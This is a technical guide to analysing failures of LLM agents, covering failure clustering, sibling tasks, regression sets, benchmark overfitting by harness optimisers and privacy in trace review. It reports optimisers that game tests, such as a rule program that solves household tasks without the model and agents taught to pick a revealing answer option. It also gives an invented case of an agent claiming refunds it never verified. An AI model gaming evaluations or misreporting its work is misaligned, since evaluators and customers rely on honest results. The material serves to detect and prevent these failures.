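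Google Cloud's *Analyze evaluation results and failure clusters* describes a tool that starts from failed evaluation criteria. It uses two lists of 13 "loss patterns" each, one for whether the agent completed its task and the other for how it used its tools. The tool assigns each failure to one or more patterns and groups similar failures. Because a failure can have several patterns, the pattern counts may add up to more than the number of failures. The tool relies on the graders' verdicts, so it can't explain a failure that the graders missed.

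With a fixed list, a team doesn't have to invent categories and can compare this month's hallucinations with last month's. Emergent categories may split or change names each time the pipeline runs, so an apparent drop in "guessed orders" may only mean that some of them are now in another group.

But a general list may not fit the shop's problems. In traces C and F, `issue_refund` timed out and the agent failed to check what had happened. Google has a pattern for tools that time out, which would direct the developers to the payment service. It also has one for agents that claim to have done something without calling the necessary tool, but in C the agent did call it. In Amazon's list, C might count as an execution error, and F as repetitive behaviour because the agent called `issue_refund` twice. Amazon's tool looks for root causes within each subcategory, so it would then not group the two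 failures, even though one repair would fix both.

Neither guide reports how often the tool assigns failures correctly. This can be difficult even for people. Atla's experts agreed far less on the type of error when they had to choose from a fixed list.

The shop can combine the two approaches by deriving categories from its first few hundred failures, having its refund expert edit them, and using the edited list for later batches. The list needs an "other" category, and when that category grows, the shop should cluster its contents. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* supports this by letting users make the category names from one step the only permitted answers in the next.

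### Where a failure mode stops

A description based only on failures is often too broad. Suppose one cluster contains 12 conversations in which the agent counted the 30-day refund period from the order date. A model that reads only these conversations may name the cluster "miscalculates refund deadlines", although the agent calculates most deadlines correctly.

For each cluster, ProbeLLM selects a few failures near the centre, which show the typical error, and some from the edge. It pairs each edge failure with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. Another language model reads all of these and describes the weakness the failures share, using the pairs to judge how far that weakness extends.

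At the shop, the most similar successful conversations might be ones in which the customer said when the parcel arrived. The agent got these deadlines right, so its arithmetic is fine, and it fails only when it has to take the date from `get_order`. The developers would therefore correct the tool's date fields rather than explain the 30-day rule to the agent again.

Huang and colleagues tested ProbeLLM on single questions with known answers. Two agent conversations usually differ in many ways, so the contrast between them only suggests an explanation. The shop could test that explanation with two tasks that differ only in whether the customer mentions the delivery date. It also has to keep and summarise its successful traces so that it can compare the failures with them.

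### Testing hypotheses on all the traces

A clustering pipeline summarises each trace once, before anybody knows which details will matter. If the summaries don't mention, for example, whether the agent looked up the refund record after a timeout, regrouping them won't show that the lookup made a difference, and somebody has to go back to the traces to find out.

Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*, automated this at Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluation services. Their system has an orchestrator agent that plans the work and writes the final report. Scout agents read a sample of traces, typically 50 to 200, and propose hypotheses, each supported by quotations. An investigator agent then tests one hypothesis on all or much of the collection. It can have a cheaper model answer the same question about every trace, store the answers in a table and compare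 groups of traces with ordinary statistics. It labels the hypothesis confirmed, refuted or inconclusive, and only confirmed hypotheses are meant to reach the report.

Suppose a scout at the shop notices traces C and F. The investigator has the cheaper model check 2,000 randomly chosen conversations for a timeout of `issue_refund` and for what the agent did next. The model finds timeouts in 31 conversations. The agent did not look up the refund record in 22 of them, and 20 of those 22 ended with a missing or double refund. It did look up the record in the other nine, and none of those went wrong. This is much better evidence than two similar summaries, although only a rerun with a changed instruction would show that the missing check is the cause.

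Omissions are a problem for this kind of search because a missing step leaves no text to find. To get around this, scouts are instructed to imagine what an agent would have written if it had taken the step, search for that text, and compare the traces that contain it with those that don't.

#### Did the reports help?

In the main experiment, 12 professional software engineers had an hour and a half to improve an agent that edits spreadsheets. Six received a report from Insights Generator and six received one from Claude Code, which also divided the work between scouts and investigators but had no shared table of answers. The engineers didn't know which system had written their report. On 100 new tasks, agents improved with an Insights Generator report passed 57.4% on average, compared with 43.2% for those improved with a Claude Code report and 27.0% for the unmodified agent.

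The gain over the unmodified agent is 30.4 percentage points, but this does not isolate the effect of the report, because no group worked without one and engineers with a programming assistant might have improved the agent considerably on their own. It is also unclear which model produced the 27.0% baseline. Manglik and colleagues describe the agent as running on GPT-5.2 in their results, but explain in their appendix that they scored the modified agents with Claude Opus 4.6 and that baselines from the two models are not comparable. If the baseline comes from GPT-5.2, part of the gain comes from the change of model.

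The 14.2-point difference between the two groups is more reliable (p = 0.016), but its 95% interval is wide, from about 4 to 25 points. All six engineers in each group received the same report, so the study compares only one report from each system, and another report from either system might have been better or worse.

The reports helped much less on APEX-Agents, a set of long tasks from law, banking and consulting. The sixteen engineers' agents scored 20.5% with an Insights Generator report and 18.4% with the rival report, while the unmodified agent scored 19.4%. The difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053).

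An automated version of the experiment did include controls without a report. Claude Code modified the agent over several rounds, and the researchers selected the version that did best on a separate validation set. The table shows how the selected versions performed on new tasks.

| What Claude Code received | Spreadsheets, first trial | Spreadsheets, second trial | APEX-Agents, tasks solved out of 144 |
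|---|---|---|---|
| Insights Generator report | 80% | 87.9% | 28 |
| Report by Claude Code with subagents | 76% | 81.8% | 23 |
| Raw traces, no report | not run | 82.8% | 39 |
| Neither traces nor report | 80% | 75.8% | 35 |
| Unmodified agent | 41–44% | not run | 30.8 (average of five runs) |

On spreadsheets, the Insights Generator report was best in one trial and no better than having no report in the other. On APEX-Agents, the selected version solved fewer tasks than the unmodified agent. Manglik and colleagues emphasise the best version from any round instead, because validation scores were poor predictors of test scores on these tasks. The best version made with Insights Generator solved 42 tasks, and the best made with the raw traces solved 39. However, the first was the best of seven rounds and the second the best of only two. Each APEX-Agents result also comes from a single trial,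 so none of these differences is reliable.

Insights Generator did not find more problems than the other systems. Manglik and colleagues pooled the findings of all the systems, merged duplicates, and checked what share of the pool each report covered. Insights Generator covered 87% on spreadsheets and 100% on APEX-Agents, while Claude Code with subagents covered 93% and 97%. The pool leaves out any problem that every system missed, so these figures don't show how complete any report is.

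LLM judges clearly preferred Insights Generator's reports when comparing whole reports. This preference weakened when the researchers removed findings that the cited traces did not support, so the judges seem to favour reports with more findings, even if some are unsupported. Twelve human experts, who agreed little with one another, gave individual findings from Insights Generator and its rival almost equal ratings, at 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5.

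The evidence behind a finding needs checking too. On two of the benchmarks, every cited trace existed, but only 62% of the quotations on one and 41% on the other matched the traces word for word. Some of the quotations that didn't match may be fair paraphrases.

The analysis can be expensive. A run cost $44 on average on the spreadsheet tasks and a set of exam questions, and about $174 on the longer APEX-Agents traces. With a limit of $10 or $25 on APEX-Agents, the system ran out of budget before testing any hypothesis, so the reports contained only untested findings. Using an open model, GLM-5.3 Flash, cut the cost of an APEX-Agents report to $19. For a small team, giving a programming agent the raw traces is a better first step, because it did about as well here and needs no extra software.

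### Why Docent moved to analysis plans

Transluce's Docent started in 2025 with summaries, search and clustering. Transluce now advises against using search and clustering as the main workflow and recommends analysis plans, which it introduced in June 2026. It keeps the old instructions only for people with saved searches.

Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) explains that programming agents can speed up trace analysis but make mistakes that are hard to see in the result. They may misread the data, make unjustified assumptions, or pick examples that support a misleading story. A person could look for these mistakes in the agent's log, but the important decisions are easy to miss among hundreds of lines.

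The programming agent writes an analysis plan, which is a short program with two kinds of step. Query steps select, group and count data with fixed rules. In reading steps, a language model answers a question about the data a query has selected. The user sees the steps, including the full prompts, in a web interface and can require approval before any reading step runs. Each result remains linked to the step that produced it.

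Clustering can still be one step in a plan. In an example from Transluce's documentation, a query selects 100 transcripts, a small model writes one or two sentences about the mistakes in each, and a larger model sorts all the notes into five to ten categories. The query takes the first 100 transcripts by ID, which gives a fair sample if the IDs are random but only the oldest transcripts if they are chronological. A reviewer can see this selection rule in the query, but not in a finished chart of categories.

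Plans don't make the language model's judgements correct. Transluce warns that a model asked to compare two traces will probably find a difference whether or not there is one. It recommends having the model assess each trace separately, then comparing the results. To find out whether a new version asks fewer questions, the shop should count the questions in each conversation rather than ask a model which version seems more hasty. A step can cite only what it received directly, so if a clustering step read summaries, somebody has to follow the links back to find the relevant line in a trace.

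### What a useful summary contains

A name such as "timeout problems" and a bar in a chart are not enough to decide on a repair. For the invented timeout investigation, a useful summary might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Pattern | After `issue_refund` times out, the agent does not check whether the refund went through |
| Count and denominator | 20 failures in 31 conversations with a timeout, out of 2,000 randomly chosen conversations |
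| Example traces | Links to three conversations, with the line of the timeout and the agent's next message |
| Counterexamples | In nine conversations the agent checked, and none went wrong. In two it did not check, but the refund happened to be correct |
| Severity | 14 customers are still waiting for their money. Six received it twice, at a cost of €310 |

The pattern affects 65% of conversations with a timeout but only 1% of all conversations, and either figure alone would be misleading. The same is true of a finding from Manglik and colleagues. On a set of difficult exam questions, 94 traces contained code that ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model. These were 84% of the wrong answers for which the agent had used Python, but 38% of all traces.

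The denominator also has to come from a sample that represents the shop's traffic. PostHog summarises a small random sample of traces every hour to save money. If every hourly sample is the same size, a conversation from a quiet night is more likely to be included than one from a busy afternoon, and the cluster sizes won't match the shop's real traffic. The counts also include the model's classification errors, which the shop can estimate from a sample labelled by its expert, as it would for an LLM judge.

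The examples should include both typical traces and some from the edge of the group, because a model can easily choose three that fit its description perfectly. Counterexamples can also change which fix is needed. If the agent had checked the refund record in most of the failed conversations too, telling it to check would be useless.

Severity needs its own line because the counts don't measure harm. Code can calculate part of the severity, for example by adding up the double payments in the refund records.

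## How does a failure pattern become a lasting test?

Suppose a cluster contains four conversations in which `issue_refund` timed out and the shop agent told the customer that the money was on its way. The agent may routinely announce refunds without checking them, or the four conversations may share another cause, such as a misleading message from one version of the payment tool. The cluster's name is a guess about the cause, and if the guess is wrong, a test based on it will measure the wrong thing.

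### Testing the guess with sibling tasks

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests guesses about why an agent failed by running the agent again. It extends ProbeLLM, which looks for weaknesses in single answers, to agents that use tools. When an agent fails a task, a language model explains the failure in four parts: the wrong or missing action, the point in the task where it happened, the condition that triggered it, and what the agent should have done. ProbeAgent then writes sibling tasks, which keep the suspected trigger but change the domain, the data or the output format. If an agent analysed a CSV file and stopped without saving its report, a sibling might ask it to query a database and save the result as JSON.

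Every new task has to pass three checks before the agent sees it:

- A reference solution must pass the grader, and doing nothing must fail.
- The grader's code must be open to inspection, with no hidden or external conditions.
- A separate model reads the instruction and the grader, looking for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked solutions.

The reviewer's reading matters because running the reference solution can't reveal a shortcut that the solution doesn't take. In 1,451 rounds of task building, the first check rejected 349 candidates, and the reviewer rejected 638 that had passed it. The most common fault, found in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that earned a pass without the intended work. In 255 rounds, the grader required something that the instruction didn't mention.

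The same agent then attempts each sibling several times, and a language model judges whether the original error came back. Different errors don't count, and each sibling counts once, no matter how many of its trials show the original error.

| Siblings tested | Siblings in which the error recurs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least three | Two thirds or more | Agent behaviour |
| At least three | Some, but fewer than two thirds | Weak |
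| At least three | None | Task-specific |
| Fewer than three | Any number | Unverified |

A plausible explanation of one trace is a poor basis for a lasting test. In this experiment, ProbeAgent proposed 239 explanations and had the budget to test 119. It tested 25 of these on fewer than three siblings. Of the other 94, 48 recurred in no sibling, 26 recurred weakly, and only 20 counted as agent behaviour.

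An error labeled "task-specific" may still occur in sibling tasks, because a few trials can miss a rare error. If an agent makes an error in 10% of the conversations that contain the trigger, there is a 39% chance (0.9^9) that the error won't appear in any of nine trials, three on each of three siblings. The shop should run more trials before it dismisses a rare error that costs money.

### How ProbeAgent groups failures by cause

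ProbeAgent also groups failures, but by their explanations rather than their outcomes. It turns each explanation into a vector, links pairs that are very similar, and asks a language model about doubtful pairs. These links can put dissimilar failures in the same group, as when A resembles B and B resembles C, but A and C have little in common. ProbeAgent therefore keeps a group only if the average similarity among its members exceeds, by a set margin, the similarity between any member and any failure outside the group. Otherwise, it cuts the group's weakest links until the group splits.

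Without this rule, 961 failures formed 23 groups instead of 505, and one group contained 650 of them. Agreement fell from 91.8% to 78.0% on failures set aside before the grouping. The language model's verdicts on doubtful pairs brought no measurable improvement. Using a single similarity threshold instead gave 92.1% agreement and avoided 7,449 calls to the model.

A model then writes a description for each group, which must fit every failure in the group and none of the 15 most similar failures outside it. Huang and colleagues tested 22 combinations of models and agent harnesses in 347 environments and collected 1,244 failures. These formed 565 groups, and 536 of the groups received a description that met the condition. One description covers agents that transfer a customer to a person and then leave out the required closing steps. An ordinary category such as "incomplete work" would mix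 this pattern with many others. In the 961-failure comparison, that category contained 264 failures from 163 different groups.

Two people checked the descriptions for 30 failures. They accepted the assigned description in 90.0% of cases and rejected a similar one from another group in 83.3%. These averages cover only 60 failure–description pairs, but they are the best evidence for the descriptions because most of the other evidence comes from one model, GPT-5.6-sol. It built and reviewed the tasks, explained the failures, wrote the descriptions and judged the matches. The 91.8% agreement measures how often the model confirmed its own assignments, and excludes failures it assigned to no group.

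Of the 565 groups, 361 contain a single failure, so most describe one incident rather than a pattern. The system tested few of the causes, as 404 groups have no linked sibling test and only 33 have the verdict "agent behaviour". A manual audit of 20 environments found a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format in six, although all 20 had passed the three checks. A team that generates sibling tasks should have a person read each one before storing it.

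### Where a repair should stop

All siblings contain the suspected trigger, so they can't show whether the error also occurs without it. For that, a team needs contrasting tasks. Yuan and Qian (2026), in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, generate four kinds of variant from each failure mode. One of their programs answered "Michael J. Fox" when the expected answer was the actor's full name, Michael Andrew Fox. The variants were:

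- Positive: a question that asks for another actor's full name, so the same correction applies.
- Negative: a question about an actress that asks for her professional name, so the correction would be wrong.
- Boundary: the original question with one change, a request for Fox's professional name.
- Stress: a question about the musician Prince's full name, with articles about several other people called Prince as distractors.

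Yuan and Qian use these variants to improve prompts, and their results suggest that what new examples target matters more than how many there are. Tuning the prompts raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 55.7 to 64.2. Adding examples generated from randomly chosen tasks lowered the score to 62.4, while examples aimed at recorded failure modes raised it to 68.2. Using the four kinds of variant raised it further, to 72.2.

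### From a failed refund to a stored test

In the shop's source trace, a customer asks for a €39 refund on a kettle. `issue_refund` times out and no refund exists, but the agent says the money is on its way. The suspected trigger is a timeout that leaves the agent unable to tell whether the refund went through.

The shop first needs a rule for this situation. It decides that, after a timeout, the agent must look up the order again. If the refund is there, the agent confirms it. If not, the agent doesn't try again, but tells the customer and hands the case to a person. A developer then builds a version of `issue_refund` that times out on purpose, and writes these tasks:

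| Task | What changes | Correct end state |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling 1 | A lamp at €52. The refund goes through despite the timeout | One refund, no handover |
| Sibling 2 | The customer writes in German and returns one of two pans. The refund does not go through | No refund, one handover |
| Sibling 3 | Two items from two orders. The first refund works; the second times out but goes through | Two refunds, no handover |
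| Contrast 1 | The kettle again, but `issue_refund` confirms the refund at once | One refund, no handover |
| Contrast 2 | The kettle again, but `issue_refund` returns "card expired" | No refund, one handover |

The reference solutions pass and an empty run fails every task. But a reviewer notices that an agent could pass sibling 2 by handing over after every timeout without looking anything up, or pass sibling 1 by always announcing success, because the refund exists in that task. The developer therefore adds a check that the agent called `get_order` after the timeout and before its next statement about the refund.

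Suppose the agent skips the lookup in siblings 1 and 2 but not in sibling 3, and handles both contrast tasks correctly. The error counts as agent behaviour because it occurs in two of the three siblings. If the agent had also announced a refund after "card expired", the explanation would be too narrow, and the developers would have to look at how the agent treats tool errors in general.

The developers change the timeout message to "Status unknown. Check the order." and rerun all the tasks several times. This tests the proposed repair, which ProbeAgent's recurrence test does not do. They add the source task, sibling 1 and both contrast tasks to the evaluation set, and hold out siblings 2 and 3 to check later repairs. The shop stores each task with a link to the original trace, the failure description, and the policy rule that the expected answer depends on.

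### Which failures deserve a test?

Building six tasks for one failure takes time, and many failures don't need it. Microsoft's guidance on analysing failed test cases recommends first sorting them into faults in the evaluation, faults in the agent's configuration, and limits of the platform. If 80% or more are faults in the evaluation, Microsoft advises teams to stop changing the agent and repair the tests. It gives no evidence for this threshold, and it recommends the analysis for as few as five failures, where four of one kind already make 80%. Sorting is still useful with so few failures, but the percentage is only a rough guide.

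For faults in the agent, Husain and Shankar recommend in *AI Evals* that a team first fix those caused by requirements it forgot to specify. They would then build automated graders for failures that persist, and reserve LLM judges for problems the team will work on repeatedly. A code check takes little effort, so it can be worth keeping even for a fault the developers have fixed.

| Failure at the shop | Repair | Lasting test |
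|---|---|---|
| Replies are too long, but nobody asked for short ones | Add a sentence to the instructions | None, unless the problem returns |
| Agent counts from the order date because `get_order` labels it only "date" | Rename the field and add the delivery date | An ordinary software test of the field, and a pair of tasks with deliveries 30 and 31 days ago |
| Agent announces refunds after a timeout without checking | Change the tool's message | Yes. Code can grade it, and a mistake costs money |
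| Agent sounds pushy when it offers a voucher | Reword the instructions, probably several times | If it persists, an LLM judge checked against expert labels |
| The payment provider is down for an hour | None in the agent | None. The shop monitors the provider |

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), which concerns fields where a company must document its testing, proposes a small, frozen set of tests covering core workflows and past failures. The set runs automatically whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change. The tests check for broken constraints, such as a new factual error, and don't require the same wording as before.

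### Should the agent pass nearly everything?

Anthropic wants the pass rate on a regression set to stay close to 100%. Husain and Shankar warn that a team whose agent passes everything is probably not challenging it enough, and that a 70% pass rate might be more meaningful. These recommendations are mostly compatible if the team keeps its regression and capability sets separate. The agent should pass the timeout task, which belongs in the regression set, every time after the repair. The task involving a customer with three refund requests belongs in the capability set, where a high pass rate would mean the shop needs harder tasks.

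Combining both sets in one score can hide a serious problem. Suppose the shop has 60 regression tasks with a pass rate of 98% and 40 capability tasks with a pass rate of 30%, for a combined rate of 70.8%. After the agent is given a new instruction, the regression rate falls to 90% and the capability rate rises to 42%. The combined rate is still 70.8%, but the agent now fails five times as many of the trials it should pass. *Beneath the Surface* (2026), which examines automatic changes to agent harnesses, found this kind of exchange, with agents solving new tasks but failing others they had solved before.

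The two sources disagree about tests that always pass. Husain and Shankar consider these tests less useful and would run them less often or retire them, especially if they need an expensive LLM judge. Anthropic wants former capability tasks to run continuously to catch any decline. Teams can usually decide how often to run a test based on its cost. Because the timeout test uses code, it can run after every change, while a judge of the agent's tone might run once before a release.

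An agent has to pass a capability task reliably before the task moves to the regression set, and a few successes are weak evidence of reliability. An agent that passes a task 80% of the time has a 33% chance of passing five trials in a row and about a 1% chance of passing 20 in a row.

If each of the 60 regression tasks has a 99% chance of passing, at least one will fail in 45% of batch runs even when the agent hasn't changed. *CASPER* (2026), a method for choosing which regression tests to run first, therefore treats a single failure as less informative than in ordinary software and looks at groups of related tests. When one task fails, the shop can run it ten more times on both the old and the new version. Even one refund to the wrong person should stop the release until somebody has read the trace.

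### Saturation, stale answers and retired tests

A capability set is saturated when the agent passes every solvable task. Progress seems to slow before that because only the hardest tasks remain, and a much better model may raise the score by only a point or two. The tasks may also be too simple to show where a model has improved. Anthropic describes how Qodo, which makes code review software, was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests asked for code in a single attempt, while the model had improved mainly on longer and more complex tasks. Qodo then built new tests in which the model works as an agent.

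Other tests become wrong because the product changes. If the shop extends its refund period from 30 to 60 days, the coffee grinder task still requires the agent to refuse a refund on day 35, so an agent that follows the new policy fails. A developer who trusts the test may then change the agent to follow the old policy. Because the shop stored the relevant policy rule with each task, it can find every task that depends on the refund period and correct them together.

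Husain and Shankar recommend finding such changes through regular error analysis. They suggest reading at least 100 new traces in each review cycle, and 10 to 20 a week between reviews, mainly unusual ones. A cycle typically lasts two to four weeks in the teams they have seen. Someone also has to be responsible for the set. Anthropic found that it worked best to have a dedicated team run the shared infrastructure while product teams and domain experts wrote most of the tasks.

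A task can be removed if, for example, the rule it tests has been abolished, the feature has been discontinued, or another task is nearly identical, but difficulty is a bad reason to remove one. Microsoft tells teams to keep improving the agent if they reached their target by removing hard cases. A short log of removed tasks, with the reason and the name of the person who decided, makes it easier to notice when hard cases are being removed.

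Adding or removing tasks, like repairing them, means that new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Suppose the agent passes 80 of 100 tasks. The shop retires 20 tasks that always pass and adds 20 recent failures, of which the agent passes five. The score falls to 65%, although the agent hasn't changed. To compare two versions of the agent, the shop should run both on the new set, or compare them only on the 80 shared tasks. Husain and Shankar suggest also using product measures over longer periods. The shop could track the share of refunds that staff later have to correct.

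### Overfitting to the known failures

An agent overfits to an evaluation set when changes raise its score on that set but not on new tasks. This can happen even if nobody copies an answer into the instructions, because developers who choose versions by score also select for luck. Suppose ten versions of the shop agent are equally good, and each passes every task with a probability of 70%. On a set of 24 tasks, the highest of the ten scores will be about 84% on average.

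Automatic optimisers worsen the problem because they can try many versions. In a common design, a language model reads the failed traces and rewrites the agent's prompts, tools or control code. The optimiser runs each new version on the same tasks and, at the end, keeps the one with the best score. Researchers call this harness evolution when the optimiser can change everything around the model.

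Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, examined where the resulting gains come from. They applied three optimisers to agents with 11 different models, on tasks in mathematics, programming, creative association and a simulated household. To measure overfitting, they disabled each shortcut they found and recorded how far the score fell. They also gave the original agent as much computing power as the tuned one, for example by letting it try several times. In the 21 cases with a statistically significant gain, overfitting explained an average of 54% of the gain and extra computing power 14%. An analysis agent and a human reviewer judged what counted as a shortcut, and the 54% covers only detected shortcuts.

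One extreme shortcut was a 503-line program of fixed rules that the optimiser wrote for a small model on ALFWorld, the household simulation. The program solved every tuning task without calling the model. Another was on a mathematics test, where 21 of the 35 tuning questions had an option stating that another answer was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. That option was always the right one, and all three optimisers taught the agent to choose it.

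### Did the gains carry over to new tasks?

Researchers check whether a gain is real by testing the agent on held-out tasks, which play no part in tuning it. Results from 2026 are mixed, but gains usually shrink on such tasks. Ding and colleagues found a smaller held-out gain in 13 of 15 cases outside ALFWorld. In four, the tuned agent did worse than the original.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found no average gain from automatic tuning on Terminal-Bench 2.1. They tuned agents on 45 tasks, chose the best version on another 10, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score across three models was 63.2% both before and after tuning. With so few test tasks, they could easily have missed a real gain of a few points. The optimiser could add little because a simple agent harness already solves most of the tasks that the models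 can solve. Automatic tuning did help on long games with detailed feedback, but it adapted the agent to each game separately, so those results don't show whether the gains carry over to new tasks.

Other experiments found gains that did carry over:

- *HarnessBank* (2026) reports significant improvements on unseen tasks in six domains. The held-out gains were 65% to 148% as large as the gains on the tuning tasks, though the paper cautions that small denominators inflate some of these ratios.
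- *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) tuned prompts on 24 tasks and tested them on 500 tasks about different topics. The score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. The gain was smaller than on the 24 tasks, which the paper attributes to choosing a winner on a small sample with a noisy judge.
- Yuan and Qian's 16.5-point improvement comes from test tasks that their optimiser never used.

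The same optimiser can do well in one experiment and badly in another. GEPA, which revises prompts using a language model's comments on failed runs, raised the average test score by 9.7 points in Yuan and Qian's comparison. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), it produced strong gains on a first group of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, but these transferred weakly or even negatively to new tasks. The experiments used different benchmarks, models and procedures, so a team can't easily predict which result it will get.

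Optimisers seem to overfit more when they get more feedback. *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) compared optimisers that saw different amounts of information about the validation tasks, the separate tasks used to choose the best version. The gap between validation and held-out results was 2.0 points with the least information and 2.9 to 3.2 points with more. Optimisers that could read the questions also quoted them in their code more often than chance would explain. Hand-written agents in the same experiment had no gap, but people can overfit too, because a developer who rewords an instruction until the same 40 failures pass is also selecting versions by their score. This usually happens more slowly, and there is much less evidence on its size.

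### Keeping some tasks out of reach

The shop can divide its tasks into a tuning set, whose traces developers and optimisers may read, a validation set for choosing between versions, and a held-out set for a final check. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, choosing between versions on separate validation tasks improved the held-out score in 10 of 16 cases and lowered it in six. *VERSE* (2026) adds that validation results can be too optimistic if the optimiser also receives them as feedback.

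Siblings 2 and 3 can show whether the timeout repair works for other refunds. But they come from a failure that the developers have studied closely, so they can't show whether the agent has improved more generally. To test general improvement, the shop needs a held-out set that includes whole failure modes and ordinary requests that nobody used for tuning. Near-copies of one conversation should all stay in the same set, whether that is the tuning set or the held-out set.

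Held-out tasks can also share a flaw with the tuning tasks. In the mathematics test, the same revealing option appeared in some held-out questions. One small tuned model correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that contained the option, but only 22 of the other 71. Its overall score of 60% would have looked like progress in mathematics. The shop's tasks would have the same flaw if no refund went through in any timeout task, because an agent that had learned to hand over after every timeout would pass the held-out tasks too. Siblings 1 and 3 therefore contain refunds that did go through.

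Once developers use a held-out set's failed traces to change the agent, those tasks become tuning tasks. Husain and Shankar describe this for LLM judges and recommend a new, untouched test set for the next final check. The shop could set aside some of each month's newly confirmed failures before anyone starts fixing them, use them for one release decision, and then move them into the ordinary evaluation set.

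## What can be done when user data may not be read?

Error analysis needs people who read traces, but a refund conversation can contain a name, a home address, a list of purchases and the reasons for returning them. The shop may have promised its customers that developers won't read this. As Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*, report, teams increasingly test agents on synthetic traces in such cases, usually without systematic checks against the real data. There are often better options, depending on the situation:

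- The agent has no users yet, so there are no conversations to read.
- Conversations exist, but the developers may not see them. The shop might let only its customer-service staff open them, or an outside company might be building the agent.
- The developers may see conversations but not store or share them. They can watch a failure happen, but can't copy it into the evaluation set.

Before launch, the shop can only ask employees or test users to try the agent, or invent inputs. After launch, it also has evidence from real users, and the rules determine how much of it the developers may use.

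### Four options in order of preference

Husain and Shankar write in *AI Evals* that nothing replaces looking at real interactions. When traces contain sensitive data, they would try these four options from top to bottom. The other two columns apply them to the shop.

| Option | Evidence that survives | Evidence that is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations from customers who consent, or from test users | Complete traces with real wording | How common each failure is, because people who consent may differ from the rest. Test users also have no money at stake |
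| Review by experts who have access | Failures in ordinary traffic, judged by somebody who knows the refund rules | The traces themselves. Developers have to rely on the experts' notes |
| Redacted or edited traces | The order of events and most of the wording | Any detail that the editing removed or changed |
| Synthetic data | Whether the agent copes with situations somebody thought of | How often these occur, and anything nobody thought of |

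Asking for consent is worthwhile even if few customers agree, since 30 conversations are enough for a first round of error analysis.

Expert review takes less time if it is part of the experts' normal work. Husain and Shankar give the example of a medical research assistant that shows a clinician the evidence behind each claim, so the clinician can correct individual claims while using the product. At the shop, staff who take over a conversation could mark whether the agent got the order, the date or the amount wrong. These marks would cover only conversations that reach the staff, so they would miss a refund that the agent wrongly paid on its own.

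If the shop is not allowed to store sensitive information, it has to redact conversations before logging them. It can also run code-based graders during the conversation and store only the results. A developer who sees a failure can note the pattern, such as "two orders contain a kettle and the agent opened the wrong one", and build a task that reproduces it with an invented customer.

### When redaction hides the failure

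In the invented trace below, a customer asks for a refund on a kettle from order 4471. The agent swaps two digits and opens order 4417, an older order by the same customer that also contains a kettle. It then refuses the refund because that order is past the 30-day refund window.

| Detail in the trace | Original | Redacted | Consistently replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Marta Vogel | NAME | Clara Brandt |
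| Order number in the customer's message | 4471 | NUMBER | 6382 |
| Order number in the agent's call to `get_order` | 4417 | NUMBER | 6328 |
| Delivery date of the order it opened | 2 March | DATE | 11 May |
| Date of the conversation | 14 April | DATE | 23 June |

In the redacted version, the agent seems to have opened the right order, and nobody can check the deadline. A reader would probably accept the refusal as correct.

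Consistent replacement gives each real value one fake value, used wherever the real one appears. The reader can then see that the agent opened a different order. The fake values should also keep the relations between the real ones. If 4471 had become 2096 and 4417 had become 7513, the reader would still see that the agent opened the wrong order, but not that it had swapped two digits. Both dates move by ten weeks, so they are still 43 days apart and fall on the same weekdays.

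To rerun the failure, the shop has to make the same replacements in the test database. Tammisto, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe the same need in Estonia's public services in *The challenge of generating and evolving real-life like synthetic test data*. There, a test person in one agency's data must have a match in every other agency's data. They also point out that somebody might reverse the anonymisation. The shop should therefore keep the list that matches real values to fake ones away from anyone who may not see the originals.

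Husain and Shankar warn that redaction tools miss some sensitive information, so a person with access should check the result. For example, the message "I need the money before my operation on Friday" contains no name or number, but it reveals something about the customer's health.

Tool calls need the same care as messages. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran agents for 1,000 invented users, then gave language models only the tool calls and asked them to infer 17 attributes of each user. The models were right in 26.25% of cases, compared with 17.97% when they guessed without seeing the tool calls. The arguments and results of the calls revealed the most. The models almost never inferred highly specific identifiers, getting 35 right out of 16,000. The tasks were based on the users' profiles, so these tool calls may contain more clues than those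 from real requests would.

The models' accuracy rose to 32.77% when they could combine a user's traces from travel, health, shopping and career advice. This is a reason to give Marta Vogel a new fake name in each conversation, unless the failure involves several conversations.

### Clio: summaries in place of conversations

Anthropic built Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read the conversations. The pipeline that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe resembles the one for clustering failures, but has a privacy measure at each stage:

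1. A model extracts attributes from each conversation, such as its topic, with instructions to leave out private information.
2. The system groups similar descriptions using k-means. It drops groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, since one person with 60 conversations could otherwise fill a group alone.
3. A model names and summarises each remaining group, again with instructions to leave out private information.
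4. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in Clio's final summaries. On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy.

A system like this could tell the shop's developers that 3% of conversations are about refunds that never arrived. It would not show them the step where the agent went wrong. Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour. For its own safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum sizes and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. The shop could similarly give developers the summaries and let a few employees look up the conversations behind them.

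Summaries for readers without access to user data should not quote customers, even though quotations are useful evidence elsewhere. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted unique strings, such as fake e-mail addresses, in about 60% of 3,000 synthetic conversations. Summaries that quoted example conversations leaked a planted string in 50 of the 52 groups of conversations that contained any. Requiring a minimum group size of 25 and redacting automatically stopped all the leaks, but reduced the number of published groups from 54 to 32. The redaction rules included patterns for the planted strings, so the test doesn't show how well the rules would catch unexpected strings.

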